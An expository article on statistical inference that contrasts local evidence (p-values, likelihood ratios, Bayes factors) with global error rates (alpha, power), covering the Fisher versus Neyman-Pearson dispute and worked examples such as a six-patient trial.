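# Local evidence and global error rates in statistical inference

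## Two questions to ask of a statistical result

Statistical inference is the practice of drawing conclusions about a population, a treatment or a process from a limited number of observations, which chance has partly shaped. We can judge such a conclusion by how strongly the data in hand support one hypothesis over another, or by how often the procedure behind it would mislead its users if they applied it repeatedly. Lew (2019), in *A reckless guide to P-values*, a chapter for laboratory pharmacologists, called these "local evidence" and "global error rates". The distinction goes back to a quarrel that began in the 1930s between Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, and the mathematicians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Most scientists now learn a blend of the methods the two sides proposed.

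Lew takes an example from the web comic XKCD in which the two questions have different answers. Researchers suspect that jelly beans cause acne. They test 20 colours separately, and only green shows a link. Suppose the test of green gives a p-value of 0.003. This means that if green jelly beans had nothing to do with acne, data showing a link at least this strong would turn up about three times in a thousand. That gives the researchers good reason to suspect the green dye. But they ran 20 tests, and a standard correction, the Bonferroni adjustment, limits the risk of any false alarm in the whole set by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20. The p-value for green is above the new threshold of 0.0025, so under the corrected rule they cannot announce a link.

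### The terms, in a trial of six patients

In *Toward Evidence-Based Medical Statistics. 1*, the biostatistician Steven Goodman (1999) describes a trial in which six patients each try two treatments, A and B. The first five do better on A and the sixth does better on B.

The null hypothesis is the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that A and B are equally good, so that each patient has a one-in-two chance of doing better on A. An alternative hypothesis is a rival to it, for instance that A wins in 80% of patients. To get from either hypothesis to a probability for the data, one also needs a statistical model, a set of assumptions about how the data came about. In this case the model assumes that the patients respond independently of one another, that the same chance applies to each of them, and that the investigator planned on six patients from the start.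 The probabilities then follow from simple multiplication:

| Patients who do better on A | Probability if A and B are equal | Probability if A wins in 80% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0.891 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.393 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.262 |

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the model both hold. Five of the six patients did better on A. The probability of that result is 0.094, and the probability of all six doing better is 0.016, so the p-value is about 0.11. This counts only extreme results in A's favour; a two-sided p-value would also count those in B's favour. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026) points out that a p-value measures the gap between the data and the whole model, not just between the data and the null hypothesis. If several of the six patients came from one family and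 tended to respond alike, a small p-value might result from that rather than from any effect of A.

Error rates are properties of decision rules. One such rule is "reject the null hypothesis if all six patients do better on A". If the treatments are equal, this rule leads to rejection in 1.6% of trials. Such a rejection is a type I error, or false positive, and its frequency is the type I error rate, or alpha. If A wins in 80% of patients, the rule leads to rejection in 26% of trials, which is the power of the test against that alternative. In the other 74%, the investigator misses a real difference, which is a type II error. A looser rule, "reject if five or more do better on A", raises the power to 66% but also raises alpha to 11%. With the number of patients fixed, the investigator can only trade one kind of error against the other. A larger trial can reduce both. All of these rates are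 known before the trial begins, and the trial's result does not change them.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. For five patients out of six, the likelihood is 0.393 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.094 for the null. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 4.2, which measures how much better the 80% hypothesis predicted the result than the null did. Unlike the p-value, it does not include the probability of six out of six, which did not occur.

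A likelihood ratio does not tell anyone how probable a hypothesis is. For that, one needs to know how plausible it was beforehand, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the data = likelihood ratio × odds before the data

A doctor who thought the 80% hypothesis a quarter as probable as the null before the trial should now think the two about equally probable, since 4.2 × 1/4 is close to 1. A more sceptical colleague who began with odds of 1 to 100 should end at about 1 to 24. The p-value is 0.11 for both, so it cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. Goodman reports that when he showed academic physicians a surprising result with p = 0.05, the overwhelming majority took it to mean at least a 95% chance that the null hypothesis was wrong.

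### Fisher's test, and Neyman and Pearson's

Fisher worked out the logic of using p-values and made them popular, though others had calculated them before him. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, traces his approach to his years at the Rothamsted agricultural station, where researchers repeatedly had to decide what to make of a novel result. To test a fertilizer, a researcher supposes that it does nothing, works out how much the yields of treated and untreated plots would then differ by chance, and sees how far out in that range the observed difference lies. The further out it lies, the smaller the p-value and the stronger the evidence against the supposition. This procedure is a significance test, and its p-value is a graded measure of evidence that the researcher is meant to weigh together with everything else known about fertilizers.

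Fisher is also the source of the 5% convention. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean one time in 20, and Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, called it "convenient" to take that point as the limit for judging a deviation significant. By "significant" he meant worth following up. According to *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a blog post on the history, he wrote in 1929 that the level was arbitrary. He had also held that a fact is experimentally established only when a well-designed experiment rarely fails to reach that level, which requires repeated success. By 1956 he was insisting, in a passage Ting quotes, that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance". But in 1925 he defended his limit by arguing that an investigator who ignored anything under two standard deviations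 would follow up a chance result only once in 22 trials. That is an argument from error rates, so Fisher's early practice was less purely evidential than his later writing suggests.

His method left many questions open. Goodman (1993), in *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood*, lists some of them: which outcomes should count as "more extreme", how to combine a p-value with other information, and how to reject a hypothesis without another to replace it.

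Neyman and Pearson started from an old puzzle about whether stars that appear close together in the sky form a real group or are close by accident. A tiny probability of the arrangement occurring by chance is not enough to show that something other than chance is at work, because every exact arrangement is improbable. If the distance between two stars can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact value has probability zero, including the unremarkable ones. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, concluded that a test based on probability theory cannot, on its own, supply "any valuable evidence" about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They proposed that an investigator can instead look for rules of behaviour which guarantee that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong".

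Their hypothesis test is such a rule. Before collecting any data, the investigator names the null hypothesis and the alternatives, decides how often each kind of error would be tolerable, and chooses a sample size that keeps the error rates within those limits. These choices fix a critical region, the set of results that will lead to rejecting the null hypothesis. The decision then depends only on whether the result falls inside the region, so a result just past the boundary leads to the same decision as one far beyond it. The investigator can use mathematics to control the risk of each error, but has to judge from the consequences which error is worse. Neyman and Pearson compared this to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which they wrote depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

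Mathematics can also be used to find the best rule, the one with the most power for a given alpha. When there is one fully specified alternative, the best rule is to reject whenever the likelihood ratio in its favour passes a fixed cut-off. The likelihood ratio is therefore central to the theory of error rates, and others use the same ratio to measure evidence. Neyman and Pearson used it to sort possible results into two groups, and had no need to report its value afterwards.

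Fisher disliked all this intensely. In his last book, which Goodman quotes at length, he attacked the view of the scientist as "an inert item in a vast cooperative concern", making automatic decisions according to rules. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson argued in print in 1955 and 1956, and the post *R.A. Fisher* (2018), on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, collects the summaries. Fisher blamed the reinterpretation of his tests on mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. Neyman replied that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternatives and the probabilities of both kinds of error. Pearson responded to the charge that Neyman had recast Fisher's tests as a commercial acceptance procedure by saying that the original heresy was Pearson's own.

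Goodman and Lew consider the two methods incompatible, but Mayo thinks this is a myth that has done a lot of damage. She can point to *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference* (Mayo and Cox, 2006), which works within the frequentist tradition yet interprets p-values as evidence in the specific case rather than over the long run. Neyman and Pearson's original texts also give her some support, since they allowed that an investigator may accept or reject with varying degrees of confidence, or remain in doubt. But Lew (2013), in *To P or not to P*, observes that their mathematics does not include that last option. The two sides perhaps disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests, but alpha and the p-value still differ in that alpha is set before there are any data and a p-value is calculated from the data.

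### Local and global

Lew's definitions are based on this difference. Local evidence is the evidence in one data set about the hypotheses of that experiment. A global error rate is a property of the sampling and analysis procedure, and it stays the same whichever data set the procedure produces. On this account, Fisher's p-value is local because it indexes the evidence in the observed data against the null hypothesis being tested, while a decision to reject at a preset alpha is global.

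Goodman compares a science that attends only to global error rates to a justice system that tries to limit the total number of wrong verdicts but does not care which defendants are guilty. The comparison is a little unfair to Neyman and Pearson, since a court that convicts few innocent people does something valuable for each person who comes before it. But it does show what they gave up. A defendant wants to know about the evidence in her own case, and she cannot learn that from the court's overall record.

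The statistician Richard Royall drew a related distinction among three questions that people tend to confuse: how to interpret the observations as evidence, what to believe, and how to act. Mayo restates it in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014). In the six-patient trial, the likelihood ratio of 4.2 measures the evidence. What to believe also depends on the prior odds, which is why the two doctors ended up with different beliefs. How to act also depends on the consequences, and a doctor might reasonably prescribe A on weak evidence if it were cheap and harmless.

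Goodman discusses a trial of hydrocortisone for chronic fatigue syndrome in which the two questions had different answers. The trial found an improvement in symptoms with p = 0.06, which is modest evidence. The case for believing in the effect was weaker still, because the improvement was small, other outcomes did not change, no earlier studies backed it up, and the proposed biological mechanism had little support. The investigators advised against the treatment, mainly because it could suppress the adrenal glands. Yet they opened their discussion section by announcing an improvement, in much the same words they might have used for a p-value of 0.001.

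Mayo writes that Royall's scheme sounds sensible "at first". In her account, evidence for a claim depends on how the test would have performed if the claim were false, so assessing evidence requires considering the procedure's error rates. Even someone who agrees with her on that point can use the three questions to work out which question a given number is being used to answer.

### One number for both jobs

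Goodman gave the name "P value fallacy" to the belief that one number can both summarize how an experiment would turn out over many repetitions and measure the evidence in a single result. The mistake is easy to make because alpha and the p-value are both tail probabilities of the same curve, calculated under the null hypothesis. The p-value can therefore look like a more precise version of alpha, an error rate specific to the data in hand.

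Goodman's earlier paper uses class rank to explain why it is wrong to read a p-value as if it were alpha. A student who ranks 15th out of 100 is told that she is "within the top 15 percent", which suggests that the school set a 15% cutoff in advance and that she could be anywhere above it. In fact, the school set the cutoff at her rank. Alpha is like a cutoff set in advance, since results may fall anywhere beyond it. The region for a p-value is defined by the result itself, so the result always lies exactly on its edge.

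Goodman's later paper adds a second argument, using the same six patients. Suppose that two investigators both saw A win five times and then B win once. The first had planned to treat six patients, and her p-value is 0.11. The second had planned to stop as soon as a patient did better on B, or after six patients if none did. Five wins for A and one for B could occur in six different orders under her plan but in only one under his, so his p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. Someone who wants to know the error rate of a procedure should expect the two figures to differ, because the two plans are different procedures. It is harder to explain why the investigator's plan should affect how strongly the same six outcomes favour A. Whether it should is one of the main disputes in the subject, and Goodman's example does not settle it. The example does show that the p-value depends on which long run the result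 is considered part of, and that the same result can be considered part of many.

In *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2023) disputes the conclusion that p-values fail as evidence. He argues that there are two kinds of p-value, which coincide in simple problems. A divergence p-value describes how far the observed data lie from what a model predicts, while a decision p-value is a by-product of a rejection rule designed for good error rates. The two can differ when the hypothesis covers a range of values. For example, one claim might be that an effect lies between −1 and 1, and another that it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Any evidence against the first claim must count at least as much against the second, because the second is a special case of the first. Suitably chosen divergence p-values meet this requirement, but decision p-values can violate it because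 they were not designed to make sense for individual samples. Greenland argues that critics have often attributed the failings of decision p-values to p-values in general. His argument supports using the p-value as a limited measure of how well data and model fit, but it does not support treating the same number as an error rate.

Common practice relies on that idea anyway. In the standard combined method, as Goodman describes it, researchers set alpha at 5% and power at 80% or more, collect the data, calculate a p-value, and reject the null hypothesis if it is below 0.05. The threshold comes from Neyman and Pearson and the p-value from Fisher, and neither side approved of the combination. Critics call the combined method null hypothesis significance testing, or NHST. Goodman found a statistics tutorial for surgeons that equated the p-value with the probability of a type I error. Some authors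 also mix the two approaches when they report results, sorting them into p < 0.05, p < 0.01 and p < 0.001 as if alpha could be chosen after seeing the data.

Lew thinks textbook writers share the blame, since many of them avoided the feud by presenting a mixture of the two methods without mentioning the disagreement. Ting points to American universities, which expanded enormously after the Second World War and needed a procedure that any newcomer could follow without much judgment or knowledge of context. The misreadings spread along with the procedure. Ting cites surveys that found them among psychologists in Britain and Germany, and later work that found similar problems among statisticians.

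The hybrid keeps Neyman and Pearson's threshold but often drops the planning that went with it. In 2015, the *British Journal of Pharmacology* told its authors to use p < 0.05 throughout a paper and to choose sample sizes by power analysis. In one issue from 2018, Lew found eleven research papers that used the 0.05 criterion. All eleven included a statement that they followed the guidelines, but only one reported a power analysis.

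## How the strength of evidence in one data set is measured

Goodman's six-patient trial gave a p-value of 0.11 and a likelihood ratio of 4.2 in favour of the 80% hypothesis. Both numbers relate to the strength of the evidence, but there is no obvious way to convert one into the other or to tell whether 4.2 is strong evidence. Statisticians who want to measure local evidence have mostly started with the likelihood ratio because it is based on a simple rule.

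### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking named this rule the law of likelihood in 1965. According to the law, data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that support. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards developed the idea in a 1972 book, and Royall made it the basis of a theory of evidence in 1997.

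Royall explained the law of likelihood with a diagnostic test. Suppose that 95% of people with a certain disease test positive, and so do 2% of people without it. A positive result is then 47.5 times as probable if the patient has the disease as if she does not. Now suppose that 100 people in every 100,000 have the disease. If all 100,000 took the test, 95 people with the disease would test positive, but so would 1,998 of the 99,900 without it. A positive result therefore raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 0.1% to 4.5%. She is still probably healthy, but the result is evidence that she is ill. Royall, in a passage that *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* quotes, called it "simply and unequivocally wrong" to read the result as evidence of good health.

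The same figures show why Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds of disease were 100 to 99,900. Of the sick, 95% test positive, and of the healthy, 2% do. Among those who test positive, the odds of disease are therefore 95 to 1,998, which is the earlier odds multiplied by 47.5, or 95% divided by 2%.

To illustrate the scale, Royall imagined two urns, one holding only white balls and the other half white and half black. Someone picks an urn and draws balls from it, putting each one back. Each white ball is twice as probable from the all-white urn, so three in a row give a likelihood ratio of 8 and five give 32. Royall proposed 8 as the benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. These are conventions, much as Fisher's 5% is, though anyone can check them against their own reaction to the urns. On this scale, the evidence from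 the six-patient trial is about as strong as two white balls in a row, and the evidence from the positive test is between five and six.

Hacking himself came to doubt that a given likelihood ratio means the same thing in two unrelated problems. In his 1972 review of Edwards's book, he wrote that he knew of no compelling argument that it does. Edwards had not tried to make such comparisons. Vieland (2016) revives the objection in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, comparing the likelihood ratio to a thermometer marked in units of volume. The mercury's volume rises with the temperature, but converting that volume to a temperature requires knowing the pressure. Royall's side has a good answer, that a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8 in every problem. But this answer works only when both hypotheses are specific enough to have a likelihood, and scientists' hypotheses often are not.

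### Hypotheses that cover many values

"A wins in 80% of patients" is a simple hypothesis because it gives a definite probability to every possible result. "A is better than B" is composite because it covers every success rate above 50%, and each rate gives the data a different probability. Royall generally kept to simple hypotheses, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, criticizes the law for this restriction.

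Vieland illustrates the difficulty with a coin that lands heads twice in ten tosses. The likelihood ratio over a fair coin is 6.9 for a 0.2 chance of heads and 4.4 for a 0.1 chance. But there is no ratio for "the coin is biased towards tails". One can instead plot the likelihood of every possible chance of heads. This curve is the likelihood function, and on the strict view it is all the evidence.

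Researchers usually want a single number, and the natural choice is the maximum ratio on the curve, here 6.9. Vieland finds several faults with it. It can never fall below 1, because some value always fits at least as well as the null, so it can never count in favour of a fair coin. It also grows with the number of quantities the researcher is free to adjust, whether or not they matter. Finally, it can fall when new data favour the same bias as the old. Suppose ten more tosses give four heads. On their own, these tosses slightly favour a tails bias, with a maximum ratio of 1.2, yet the maximum ratio for all twenty tosses is 5.2, lower than after the first ten. Ratios between two fixed simple hypotheses do not have this last problem, because one can multiply the ratios from the two sets of tosses.

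The Bayes factor takes an average where the maximum ratio takes the peak. Under each hypothesis, the analyst works out the probability of the data for every value that the hypothesis allows, and averages these probabilities using weights that reflect how plausible each value was beforehand. The weights are the prior. Then:

Bayes factor = average probability of the data under the alternative ÷ average probability of the data under the null

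When both hypotheses are simple, there is nothing to average, and the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. In general, multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds after the data, as with the likelihood ratio. To compute it, the analyst has to specify how plausible the different parameter values are within each hypothesis, but not how probable the hypotheses themselves are.

The choice of weights can change the Bayes factor substantially. If an investigator in the six-patient trial considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible under the alternative, the average probability of five wins in six is 1/7 and the Bayes factor is 1.5. If she is sure that A is no worse than B and spreads the weight evenly from 50% to 100%, the Bayes factor is 2.9. Putting all the weight on 80% gives the original 4.2. Success rates that make the data improbable lower the average,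 so a vaguer alternative usually has less support.

Critics, including followers of Royall and frequentists, object that a measure of evidence should not depend on who does the analysis. One response is to let a formal rule choose the prior, as the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys did when he developed Bayes factors in the 1930s. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) points out that some of these rules give different priors for different experimental designs, so the Bayes factor can depend on the design as well as the data. A defender of Bayes factors can also reply that "A is better by some amount" is too vague to predict anything, and that saying which amounts are plausible is part of stating the hypothesis. This seems right, but it means that two people who report Bayes factors of 1.5 and 2.9 for the same trial are measuring the evidence for different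 hypotheses, even if both call theirs "A works".

### Whether a p-value measures evidence

Much of the p-value's appeal is that it requires neither a prior nor a stated alternative. Jeffreys thought it strange to use as evidence because it includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed, so a researcher may reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict results that never happened. Lew replies in *To P or not to P* that a measure of extremeness has to refer to a range of cases. He gives the example of a friend who is taller than 99% of Australian men, a statement people accept even though it depends on the heights of others.

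Lew's main argument comes from a simulation of a million t tests, each comparing two groups of ten, with the true difference between the groups ranging from −4 to 4 standard deviations. He selected the tests with a p-value very close to 0.01 and counted how often each true difference had produced one. Since every difference was equally likely, the counts trace a likelihood function. A true difference of 1.5 standard deviations was about 17 times better supported than no difference, and a difference of 2 about six times. These figures are for two-sided p-values, which do not record the direction of the effect, so the curve has matching peaks on either side of zero. A researcher who also uses the direction can discard one peak, which roughly doubles the ratios.

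For a given test and sample size, each p-value corresponds to exactly one likelihood function. Lew concludes that p-values summarize evidence by identifying these functions, not by their size. He prefers one-sided p-values for this purpose because their likelihood functions have a single peak, though he thinks two-sided ones are adequate if the researcher also reports the direction of the effect.

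Likelihood functions help with an old complaint that the same p-value means different things at different sample sizes. Lew compares p = 0.025 from groups of 3 with p = 0.025 from groups of 100. With 100 in each group, the likelihood function is narrow and lies close to zero, so the true effect is probably small but unlikely to be zero. With 3 in each group, zero is again poorly supported, but the function is so wide that the true effect could be very different from the observed one. Lew argues that evidence has specificity as well as strength, and that researchers should always report the sample size with the p-value.

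This defence of reporting p-values is fair, but making it means conceding a good deal to the critics. Lew could agree with the American Statistical Association's 2016 warning, quoted by Chugg and colleagues, that a p-value "by itself" is not a good measure of evidence. A large p-value on its own also cannot show that the null hypothesis is true. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (Evans, 2024) explains that when the null is true and the test statistic is continuous, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally probable. A value of 0.97 is therefore no more typical of a true null than a value of 0.03.

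### How much evidence p = 0.05 can represent

Papers rarely show the likelihood function, but readers can still work out the most evidence against the null that a given p-value could represent. Suppose a test of a normally distributed mean with a known standard error finds an observed mean z standard errors from the null value. The likelihood function peaks at the observed mean, where it is exp(z²/2) times as high as at the null, so this is the largest likelihood ratio that any hypothesis about the mean can have against the null. For a two-sided p-value of 0.05, z is 1.96 and the ratio is 6.8. This is below Royall's benchmark of 8, even though the hypothesis was chosen after seeing the data.

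More realistic alternatives give lower ratios. A researcher who runs a two-sided test usually has not committed to a direction. If she gives equal weight to effects above and below the null value, half the weight goes to effects in the wrong direction and the ratio drops to 3.4. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) compares several such restrictions on the alternative. The table gives the highest possible odds against the null under each, assuming even odds beforehand.

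| What the alternative may be | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single value, chosen to fit the data | 3.9 | 6.8 | 28 | 224 |
| Any spread of values symmetrical about the null | 1.9 | 3.4 | 14 | 113 |
| A symmetrical spread with a single peak, at the null | 1.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 55 |
| A normal curve centred on the null | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 42 |
| The formula 1/(−e p ln p) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 53 |

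Sellke and colleagues proposed the formula in the last row, which needs only the p-value. Under the null, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. A real effect makes small p-values more common, which Sellke and colleagues describe with the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of ξ concentrate the p-values closer to zero. For an observed p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37, the density is highest when ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals 1/(−e p ln p). At p = 0.05 this is about 2.5. An average over different values of ξ cannot exceed the maximum, so the limit holds for any prior on ξ. They also show that it holds for a much wider class of alternatives, roughly those under which p-values become more and more concentrated as they approach zero. The formula's close match with the third row also supports it, because many statisticians think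 that a reasonable prior for a two-sided test should be symmetrical with its peak at the null.

If the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is at most 2.5, someone who began with even odds should still give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 29% after seeing p = 0.05. Most of the physicians in Goodman's informal survey would have said 5% or less.

Small samples allow somewhat higher ratios because the t test accounts for having to estimate the standard deviation. The peak ratio in a one-sided t test at p = 0.05 is about 6 with six observations and 4.6 with thirteen, and it approaches 3.9 as the sample grows. With only two observations it can reach 41, but that requires an observed effect of more than four standard deviations. All of these ratios are calculated by setting the true mean equal to the observed mean, which is almost certainly wrong. Allowing for the usual distance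 between the two lowers the ratio to about 4 or less in one-sided tests and about 7 or less in two-sided tests, unless the sample is tiny. The two-sided figure is higher because p = 0.05 in a two-sided test requires a more extreme result.

These are all upper limits, and the evidence may be much weaker or even favor the null. Sellke and colleagues show this by looking at how often p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05. Under the null, this happens 1% of the time. If the true effect is two standard errors, it happens 3.7% of the time, and no other effect size makes it noticeably more likely. If the true effect is four standard errors, it happens only about 0.5% of the time, because such a large effect nearly always produces a much smaller p-value. A p-value of 0.045 is therefore mild evidence for the null over an effect of that size.

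The limit can also be much higher than the true odds when a study is small. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* applies the formula to an experiment in which psychologists made participants' Asian identity salient and then tested their willingness to wait for a reward. The treatment group made the patient choice 87% of the time, compared with 74% in the control group (p = 0.001). The formula allows odds of up to 53 to 1, but the paper warns that the true figure is probably far lower. The study had little power, so such a striking result would not have been very likely even with a real effect of plausible size.

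Bayes factors with a specific prior show roughly how far below the limits real results tend to fall. Jeffreys calculated them in 1938 for t tests that just reached Fisher's 5% level, and *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* reproduces his table. The odds against the null never exceeded about 2 to 1, and they fell from 1.9 to 1 at a sample size of about ten to 1.4 to 1 at about thirty. *Estimating the evidential value of significant results in psychological science* did similar calculations for a large collection of statistically significant published findings. Only 54.7% had a Bayes factor of 10 or more, and about half of the rest were below 3. No result with a p-value above 0.005 could reach 10 with the priors used.

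Lew does not accept that any of this shows that p-values "overstate" evidence. He argues that they would do so only if researchers misjudged what a given p-value is worth, which experiments on researchers would have to settle. The example of Goodman's physicians suggests that many do misjudge it. Lew's stronger argument is that the large gaps between p-values and Bayesian probabilities arise mostly because the Bayesian calculation places a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero. When the question is only whether an effect is positive or negative, there is no such lump, and one-sided p-values come much closer to the Bayesian answer. Sellke and colleagues agree that their results apply mainly to precise null hypotheses. They think these hypotheses are often reasonable, since many experimental drugs do almost nothing, and the calculations barely change if "zero" means any effect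 smaller than a quarter of a standard error. They recommend that researchers with a definite alternative in mind calculate a proper Bayes factor instead of using the formula.

### What these measures take for granted

A likelihood ratio measures how well one hypothesis fits the data compared with another, not whether either fits well. If A did better in 50 of 100 patients, the ratio would favor the hypothesis that it does better in 80% of patients over the hypothesis that it does so in 90% by a factor of about three trillion, even though both fit the data very badly. The ratio also depends on which alternatives people are willing to consider, since anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits perfectly, such as that a deck consists entirely of copies of the card just drawn.

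Sometimes there seems to be evidence against a hypothesis even without a serious rival. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of bits is random by compressing it with the program zip. If the bits came from fair coin flips, the chance that zip would shorten the string by 20 bits or more is at most one in a million. That result would be good reason to doubt the coin flips, yet nobody would propose that zip's coding scheme produced the string. Royall's followers, who insist that evidence is always comparative, are right that improbability under one hypothesis is not enough, as Neyman and Pearson's stars showed. But the zip result is more than improbable, because the tester fixed beforehand what kind of pattern would count. The same is true of a small p-value from a sensible test.

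All of these measures also depend on the statistical model being correct. Suppose that the observations are correlated, and the true standard error is 1.5 times the one the researcher calculated. A result that she reports as z = 1.96 should be z = 1.31, and the maximum likelihood ratio falls from 6.8 to 2.3. She could not detect this error from the ratio alone. Mayo remarks in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* that she does not know whether Royall ever discusses how to check a model. P-values work well for checking models because they do not require an alternative hypothesis.

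Statisticians also disagree about what a measure of evidence should do. Evans observes that no definition of statistical evidence has ever been generally accepted. Chugg and colleagues collected 21 criteria from the likelihood, Bayesian and error-probability traditions and from more recent work, and compared the main candidate measures on each. The table shows seven of these criteria and considers the likelihood ratio only for simple hypotheses.

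| Criterion | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | Only if a rule sets the prior |
| Can count against one hypothesis without a rival | Yes | No | No |
| Handles hypotheses that cover many values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has the same meaning at every sample size | No | Yes | Yes, but only partly if a rule sets the prior |
| Favours the true hypothesis more and more as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
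| Does not depend on results that might have occurred but did not | No | Yes | Yes, unless a rule sets the prior |
| Limits how often false alarms occur in the long run | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

The p-value is rated only "partly" independent of the analyst because the same problem often has several valid p-values, and somebody has to choose the test. Chugg and colleagues warn against adding up the ratings, since statisticians in the different traditions do not give the criteria equal weight and reject some of them outright. They argue for e-values. An e-value is a newer measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. Some of the 21 criteria come from the literature on e-values, which helps their case a little, but they acknowledge that no e-value meets every criterion either.

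The traditions differ most in the last row of the table. In the error-probability tradition, the purpose of measuring evidence is to limit how often people are misled, while Royall's followers do not think a strong result needs any such guarantee. The likelihood ratio provides one anyway, because if a simple null hypothesis is true, a ratio of 20 or more in favour of a rival fixed in advance will occur in at most one study in 20. The same limit applies to a Bayes factor when the null is simple. When the null covers many values, the limit generally holds only on average over those values, and false alarms may be more frequent for some of them.

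## What an error rate says about the case at hand

Alpha and power are most useful to someone who makes the same kind of decision many times. For example, a medicines regulator might approve a drug whenever the investigators can reject the null hypothesis that it does nothing. Suppose she requires an alpha of 5% and a power of 80% against the smallest effect worth having. On average, she will approve about 5% of the ineffective drugs that come before her, and at least 80% of those with that effect or a larger one. These rates hold even if the drugs treat different diseases, and she does not need to know how many of them work. The same reasoning applies to a factory inspector who accepts or rejects batches of goods.

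These guarantees matter less to a scientist trying to understand one result. Lew thinks hypothesis tests suit clinical trials, which usually come after years of preliminary work and are meant to give a definite answer to one question. A false positive there can lead doctors to adopt a useless treatment. A laboratory pharmacologist runs a series of cheap, linked experiments and can easily follow up a doubtful result with another. She draws her conclusion from all of them together, so a yes-or-no verdict on each one discards information she needs.

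The guarantees also depend on fixing alpha and the sample size before collecting data. Suppose a researcher gets p = 0.0008 and reports that she tested at an alpha of 0.001. If she would also have claimed an effect at p = 0.04, her real rule was to reject whenever p fell below 0.05, and her type I error rate is 5% whatever alpha she reports. An error rate depends on what a researcher would have done with other results, so nobody can calculate it from her actual result alone.

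### A rejection that goes against the evidence

An example shows how much a test's error rates can differ from the evidence in one result. Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is that their mean is 0, and the alternative is that it is 0.5. An investigator takes 100 measurements, so the standard error of the observed mean is 1/√100, or 0.1. She observes a mean of 0.196, which gives z = 1.96 and a two-sided p-value of 0.05, and she rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Her test has a power of 99.9%.

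But 0.196 is closer to 0 than to 0.5. It is 1.96 standard errors above the null value and 3.04 below the alternative. The height of a normal curve d standard errors from its centre is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so the likelihood ratio in favour of the null is

exp(−1.96²/2) ÷ exp(−3.04²/2) ≈ 15

The investigator has used a test with excellent error rates to reject the hypothesis that her data support. If she had taken only ten measurements, z = 1.96 would have meant an observed mean of 0.62, and the data would have favoured the alternative by about 6 to 1. The table shows how the evidence changes with the sample size while z and the p-value stay the same.

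| Measurements | Observed mean when z = 1.96 | Power at alpha = 5% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 35% | 6.4 for the alternative |
| 20 | 0.44 | 61% | 6.6 for the alternative |
| 50 | 0.28 | 94% | 2.0 for the alternative |
| 100 | 0.20 | 99.9% | 15 for the null |
| 200 | 0.14 | over 99.9% | 69,000 for the null |

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test rejects when the likelihood ratio passes a cut-off. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) points out that this cut-off has to move as the sample grows to keep alpha fixed. With ten measurements, a test that rejects at z = 1.96 requires a ratio of at least 6.4 to 1 in favour of the alternative. With 100 measurements, the same test rejects even when the ratio favours the null by 15 to 1.

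The stated error rates are still correct. With 100 measurements, the investigator goes against the evidence when z falls between 1.96 and 2.5, which happens in 1.9% of studies if the null is true and in 0.5% if the alternative is true. When the alternative is true, z is usually near 5, which is overwhelming evidence for the alternative. Someone who knows only that the investigator rejected the null should therefore treat the rejection as evidence for the alternative, with a ratio of 99.9% to 5%, or about 20. If they then learn that z was 1.96, they should switch to a ratio of 15 for the null. The ratio of 20 is an average over every result that would have led to rejection, so there is no reason to use it once the actual result is known.

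Particle physicists sometimes face the same problem. In *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*, Demortier and Lyons (2014) imagine an experiment that should record one event if there is no new particle and ten if there is. It records ten, which gives a p-value of about one in ten million and a likelihood ratio that favours the new particle by a factor of more than a million. The physicists then run the experiment ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 and 100 events, and they record 30. The p-value is still only 2.5 in ten million, but the likelihood ratio now favours the hypothesis of no new particle by a factor of about a billion.

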